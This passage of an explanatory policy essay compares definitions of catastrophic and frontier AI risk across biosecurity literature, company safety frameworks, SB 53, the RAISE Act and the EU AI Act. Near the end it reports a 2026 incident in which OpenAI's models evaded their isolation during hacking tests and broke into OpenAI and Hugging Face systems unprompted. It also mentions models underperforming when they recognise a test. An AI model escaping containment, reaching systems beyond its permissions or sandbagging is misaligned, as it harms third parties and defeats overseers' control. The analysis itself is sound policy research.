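5. Governments and companies fail to control the outbreak. This depends on vaccines, factories, hospitals and public cooperation, and again no test of the model can measure it.

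The Center's threshold is at the fifth step, while most of the evidence about AI concerns the first two. Two models with the same test scores could therefore pose different risks in different years if the world's defences changed in between. AI may also change those defences. Pannu lists ways it could help detect outbreaks, develop vaccines and manage supplies, none of which is measured by a test that looks only for dangerous abilities.

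Biological AI models are harder to test than language models. The Center argued in 2024 that uplift trials alone suit them poorly, because the main worry is that they will produce new information rather than spread what already exists. It is also unclear what the comparison group should use instead of the model. Testers who asked such a model for a dangerous design might get one, so the Center recommended safer substitutes.

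Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, treat an attack as six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. If an attacker must complete all six, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, assuming that the earlier stages have succeeded:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Suppose planning succeeds half the time and the other five stages together succeed once in a thousand attempts. The overall chance of success is then 1 in 2,000. A model that improved only planning could at most double this, to 1 in 1,000. The physical stages start from a much lower chance, so improving them could raise the overall chance by more. Attackers may also have a choice of routes at some stages. If two independent routes each work 10 percent of the time, the chance that at least one works is 19 percent, so a calculation that includes only one route will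 be too low.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable real ones. Researchers in computer security can check their estimates against records of real break-ins, but there is almost no modern record of successful, sophisticated biological attacks. Anterola and colleagues therefore conclude that experts' estimates can't yet support a numerical threshold for biological risk.

### What have the tests found?

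Arguably, nobody had demonstrated the risk by the end of 2024. Pannu and colleagues describe two small studies, released in late 2023 and early 2024, in which people role-played attackers and planned an attack. Those who used a leading language model did not do significantly better than those who used ordinary search engines. Besides a good plan, a real attacker also needs equipment, practical skill and time. The Center itself wrote in 2023 that it was still unclear how far AI would lower these barriers.

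Pannu and colleagues replied that the studies were small and had tested models from mid-2023, and that later models might well do better. In one of the studies, experts who used OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures, though the differences were not statistically significant.

The later evidence is much stronger on models' knowledge. Anterola and colleagues report that the best models score about 52 percent and experts about 22 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes practical laboratory knowledge. Models have also reached the top of the scale on an older set of questions about planning.

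The results are less clear when people use the models. In Anthropic's trials, people's protocols (their written instructions for laboratory work) scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, as without it. With Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, the figure was 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The trials were small and were reported without margins of error, so the rise and the dip may both be noise. A model might also recognise that it is in a test and perform below its ability. Doubling the score of a written protocol also doesn't double the chance of a successful attack, as the formula above shows.

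The physical barriers are falling too. AI systems now help plan experiments, guide people through laboratory work and operate equipment. Scientists have built working viruses from genomes designed by AI, though Pannu notes that these viruses infect bacteria. Anterola and colleagues write that none of the work they review on these trends shows AI taking someone all the way to a weapon, but they treat the remaining barriers as temporary. Specialists still disagree about how to recognise the danger. Mount (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* that a June 2025 meeting of experts found bottlenecks in how people understand and identify these threats.

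The sceptics' claim that language models add little beyond what a search engine provides is therefore out of date. But on the evidence available by spring 2026, they were still right that nobody had shown large uplift across every stage of an attack.

### The companies' thresholds

AI companies have to make decisions before this dispute is over. Each of the three companies below uses capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which it commits to stronger safeguards. The table is based on a comparison that Anterola and colleagues published in July 2026.

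| | Anthropic (April 2026 policy) | OpenAI (April 2025 policy) | Google DeepMind (September 2025 policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Meaningful help for novices to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
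| Upper threshold | Significant help for groups such as expert-backed teams to cause damage far beyond COVID-19 | Helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or doing the full engineering work without people | None published |
| Findings | Lower: treated as crossed since May 2025, as a precaution. Upper: not crossed in April 2026 | Lower: GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 treated as having crossed it, the first explicitly as a precaution. Upper: tests of GPT-5.5 aimed to rule it out | Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it in November 2025 |

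The lower thresholds are mainly about how many people could carry out an attack. The upper ones are about the most harm an attack could cause, so they are closer to the Center's concern with the worst events. But none of these thresholds depends on whether governments and companies could control the result.

Anthropic's upper threshold comes nearest to a definition of a catastrophic event. Version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy requires that the weapons have the potential for damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". Like Watson's comparison with the 1918 influenza, this uses a familiar pandemic instead of a number, and it is just as ambiguous. The policy doesn't specify whether to compare deaths, economic losses or both, or how much greater the damages must be. For example, the 1918 influenza killed roughly three to seven times as many people as COVID-19 did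 in 2020 and 2021, but it is unclear whether a weapon that could kill that many would meet the threshold.

COVID-19 is also an awkward measure because its damage depended partly on the response. Someone who applies Anthropic's threshold must therefore assume something about the response, even though control isn't part of its wording.

In April 2026 Anthropic judged that neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor its more capable Claude Mythos Preview had crossed the upper threshold. For Mythos Preview, the evaluators found no plan that had both gained greatly from the model and looked likely to succeed. The finding for Opus 4.7 depended on how Anthropic read the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a literal reading, many models already gave "significant help" to people working on new weapons of this kind, but it rejected that reading because it didn't match the danger the policy was meant to address.

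On 26 May 2026 Anthropic revised the upper threshold to match that danger better. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that a model must now be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on its face it is a much harder test than "significant help". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July.

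A model can require safeguards without reaching the upper threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic has committed to filters, access controls and security measures for any model that reaches either of its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. The April findings used the older wording, so they don't show whether models released since then meet the new one.

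## How do definitions of catastrophic and frontier AI risk compare with it?

Researchers at Cambridge have already applied the 2017 wording outside biology, in the introduction to *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023). The introduction gives three characteristics, any one of which is enough to make a risk a global catastrophic risk. One is a "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector together can't control, and a note credits Schoch-Spana and colleagues for this wording. The others are significant harm on a global scale, such as a large and sudden fall in population, and the failure of critical global systems.

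This version doesn't require a biological agent, so a volcano, a nuclear war or an AI system could cause the disaster. It also leaves out the sentence about sustained damage. Because an event needs only one of the characteristics to qualify, a high death toll may be enough even if the world could have controlled the event.

In the book's chapter on military AI, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke use a threshold of 1 million deaths. Beard and colleagues list this figure beside two others from the wider literature, 10 percent and 25 percent of the world's population. With 8 billion people in the world, the highest threshold is 2,000 times the lowest. The 2017 wording was borrowed for a definition covering every kind of global catastrophe, and nobody in the book singled it out as the right one for AI.

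The US government has also put AI and pandemics under one definition, though without the control test. In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The assessment, published by the research organisation RAND (2024), covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" on a global scale or cause extinction.

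RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) lists the six hazards examined by the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND runs: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes. The center included both natural pandemics and those from synthetic biology, much as the 2017 definition does. The chapter on AI treats it partly as a route to other hazards, including nuclear war and pandemics, and also considers "global human disempowerment".

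A loose definition is good enough for comparing hazards, but laws and company policies use the definition to determine when duties apply, so they need a clearer threshold.

### Four definitions of harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on its models' most dangerous abilities. Its main term is "severe harm", which means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI calls this a high bar. In August 2026, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework. It was still applying the framework in September, when *Path to Astra* placed a new model at the highest level for hacking ability.

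California's threshold is far lower. The State of California's *SB 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
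- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Harm from a model's information doesn't count if people could find much the same information publicly from a source other than such a model.

As amended, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same threshold and the same three routes (New York State Senate, 2026). The companion bill in the State Assembly excludes falls in share value from property damage. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI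 law.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the term "systemic risk" and sets no minimum amount of harm. The risk must come from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and be able to spread widely through the products and services that depend on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the four types of systemic risk named in the EU's code of practice for these models: cyber offence, weapons of the kinds in SB 53, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

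| | 2017 definition | OpenAI's framework | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Any biological agent, whether natural, deliberate or accidental | Abilities of OpenAI's models in biology and chemistry, hacking, and self-improvement | A frontier model, by one of three routes | The most advanced general-purpose models |
| Speed | Sudden | Immediate, unless the harm is beyond remedy | A single incident | No condition |
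| Scale | Extraordinary and widespread | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Significant impact on the EU market |
| Control | Beyond governments and companies together | No separate condition | Loss of control over the model is one route | No condition |
| Lasting damage | Sustained damage to governments, economies or security | Relevant only if the harm is beyond remedy | No condition | No condition |

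OpenAI's framework is the most similar to the 2017 definition. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the resulting harm would be immediate, or inevitable because no remedy would be feasible. This is looser than the 2017 definition's requirement that an event be both sudden and beyond control, since a slow harm can qualify if nobody can repair it. OpenAI also warns that a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions "with few available societal safeguards", which is close to the Center's reasoning about pandemics.

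Nothing in these passages suggests that OpenAI took the idea from the Center. OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework as a partial source for its criteria. It also uses the conditions to help choose which abilities to track, but it defines severe harm only by casualties and economic damage.

### Why the laws use numbers

Companies need to know whether a legal duty applies to them. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If the law defined a catastrophe as an event that governments and the private sector could not control, a developer could dispute such a penalty for years. A casualty threshold is easier for a court to apply because casualties can be counted.

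Both state laws use the figure of 50, but they define a risk, so until something goes wrong a developer still has to forecast whether its model could contribute to that many casualties. It can know in advance whether the law covers it, which under SB 53 depends on the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update those definitions, favouring ones that are simple, that developers can apply before they start training, and that outsiders can verify. The review doesn't have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

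The EU managed without a number for harm because it put one on the model instead.

The choice of 50 also looks somewhat arbitrary. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The implied exchange rate between lives and money varies even more. California treats $1 billion of damage as equivalent to 50 casualties, or $20 million per casualty, while Bostrom and Ćirković's upper markers of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion imply $1 million per death.

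OpenAI now uses two thresholds. In May 2026 it published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with the new laws (OpenAI, 2026). The new policy sets the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and notes that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. The *Preparedness Framework* threshold is at least 40 times higher for deaths and higher still for damage.

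The thresholds for SB 53's catastrophic risk and OpenAI's severe harm are both far below the scale of the events the Center had in mind. SB 53's threshold of fifty deaths is a millionth of the lower estimate of the 1918 influenza's death toll. On Millett and Snyder-Beattie's six-category scale, SB 53's threshold falls in the second-lowest category and OpenAI's in the third-lowest.

SB 53's low threshold is reasonable for a law whose duties are mainly to publish safety plans and report incidents. A state that waited for a worldwide disaster before requiring a report would learn about the danger too late. But because the threshold is low, showing that a model posed no catastrophic risk under SB 53 would be a very strong assurance, while finding that it did pose one would be almost no evidence about whether society could cope with the result.

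### What "frontier" describes

"Catastrophic" describes a harm, while "frontier" describes a model. Both state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that its developer trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The EU Act as adopted sets the threshold at 10²⁵. A model above that threshold is presumed to match the most advanced ones unless its provider shows otherwise, and the European Commission can designate models below it. The EU therefore considers a model's ability relative to others as well as the computation used to train it.

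A developer with 100,000 chips that each perform a quadrillion (10¹⁵) useful operations a second would reach the EU figure in about 28 hours and the Californian one in about 12 days. The developer can do this calculation before training starts, and an outsider who knows roughly how many chips it has can check the answer. Nobody can calculate a model's ability to help with a biological weapon in the same way.

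Computation is only a proxy for danger. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The count covers the computation used to train a model but not the computation used later to run it, and does not account for the tools people connect to it. Better training methods also let developers get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold can exclude increasingly capable models over time.

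The law also applies only to models trained on broad data for general use. A specialised biological model, like those Pannu warned Congress about, would probably fall outside it however much computation its developer used. Only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. Revenue is a reasonable test of whether a developer can afford to comply, but a poor indicator of how dangerous its models are.

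SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only disasters to which a frontier model contributes, so the same disaster may or may not count depending on the model involved. If an attacker used a smaller model to start a pandemic, the risk would not have been "catastrophic" under the law, however many people died. The 2017 Johns Hopkins definition, by contrast, covers an outbreak from any source.

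OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* avoids this problem by assessing models' abilities directly. OpenAI notes that the framework doesn't depend on the computation figures in the laws. The drawback is that OpenAI makes the assessment itself.

### "Sudden" and "control" applied to AI

Palmer and colleagues objected to the word "sudden" in the biological definition, and the objection is stronger for AI. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, such as a takeover by a highly advanced AI system. An accumulative risk builds up as many smaller harms weaken economic and political systems, until society collapses after a further shock that it would have survived in a healthier state.

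The 2017 definition handles decisive risks well. It covers accumulative risks only if the event is counted from the final shock, because a collapse counted from the first small harm would not be sudden.

Some people expect no final shock. At a RAND event in 2024, according to RAND's newsletter, the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux described AI as a possible "slow-moving catastrophe". He worried about harms that gradually weaken the institutions people need to live meaningful lives. Such harms would not be "sudden" on any reading of the Johns Hopkins definition. SB 53 also excludes them, because it requires the harm to come from a single incident.

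The control clause has a different problem. The 2017 definition uses "control" to mean the ability of governments and companies to contain an event, but in AI policy the word usually means people's ability to direct a model or shut it down. SB 53 uses it this way when it refers to a model evading the control of its developer.

An incident in the summer of 2026 illustrates the difference. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, with some safeguards reduced to measure the full risk. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped its frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use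 internet-connected tools, and restored the jobs as it tightened security. It also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

OpenAI had lost control of its models in the second sense, since its containment had failed. But it could still stop the runs and change its systems, so the incident would fall far short of the 2017 definition, which covers disasters beyond the collective capability of governments and companies to control.

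The models evaded their developer's control, which is one of the three ways a catastrophe can arise under SB 53, but the law also requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The developer might not have to report an incident like this, because a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test is designed to provoke an escape.

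A model's escape from its developer could still lead to an event beyond collective control, much as a laboratory leak could lead to a pandemic. The outcome would depend on whether anyone could find the model, cut off its access to computers and repair the damage. The company best placed to stop the model may be the one that lost control of it, so anyone applying the 2017 definition would have to judge how much help to expect from that company.

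### Three invented events

The table shows how three invented events score under the 2017 definition, OpenAI's definition of severe harm and SB 53. For the loss of human control, "AI systems" replaces "biological agents" in the 2017 text.

| | 2017 definition | OpenAI's severe harm | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted biological attack, contained after 60 deaths | No | No | Yes, if a frontier model gave expert-level help |
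| AI-enabled pandemic, 20 million deaths | Arguable | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| Slow loss of human control over AI, no deaths | No | Only if the economic damage is large enough | No |

The attack with 60 deaths shows how low the threshold in California's SB 53 is. The attack fails the control clause of the Johns Hopkins definition because health authorities contained it, and it was neither extraordinary nor widespread. OpenAI's threshold would require at least thirty times as many deaths, but the attack narrowly qualifies under SB 53, provided that the attacker couldn't have found similar help in public sources.

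The pandemic is harder to classify than its death toll suggests. Twenty million deaths is a third more than the estimate for the first two years of COVID-19, but only 40 percent of the lower estimate for 1918, so Watson's shorthand would exclude it. Under the written definition, whether it qualifies depends on why so many people died. If no country had a vaccine or could make one in time, the pandemic was beyond collective control. If some countries contained it while others ignored the warnings, its classification would be disputed for the same reason as COVID-19's. OpenAI's definition avoids that dispute because the number of deaths is enough for the pandemic to qualify.

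In the last hypothetical event, companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems over twenty years, until people can no longer take them back. On a literal reading, this meets the control clause better than any pandemic could, because the loss of control is permanent. It doesn't meet the full definition because it isn't sudden and, on a strict reading, because nobody died.

It might not count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework either, because the economy could be growing throughout. The framework tracks self-improvement in AI, partly because rapid progress could threaten human control, so OpenAI might notice the danger even if its definition of harm didn't cover the result. SB 53 would cover the event only if a single incident caused casualties or property damage. The EU's definition is the most likely of the four to cover it, because it includes foreseeable harm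 to society as a whole and doesn't require the harm to happen quickly or cause deaths.
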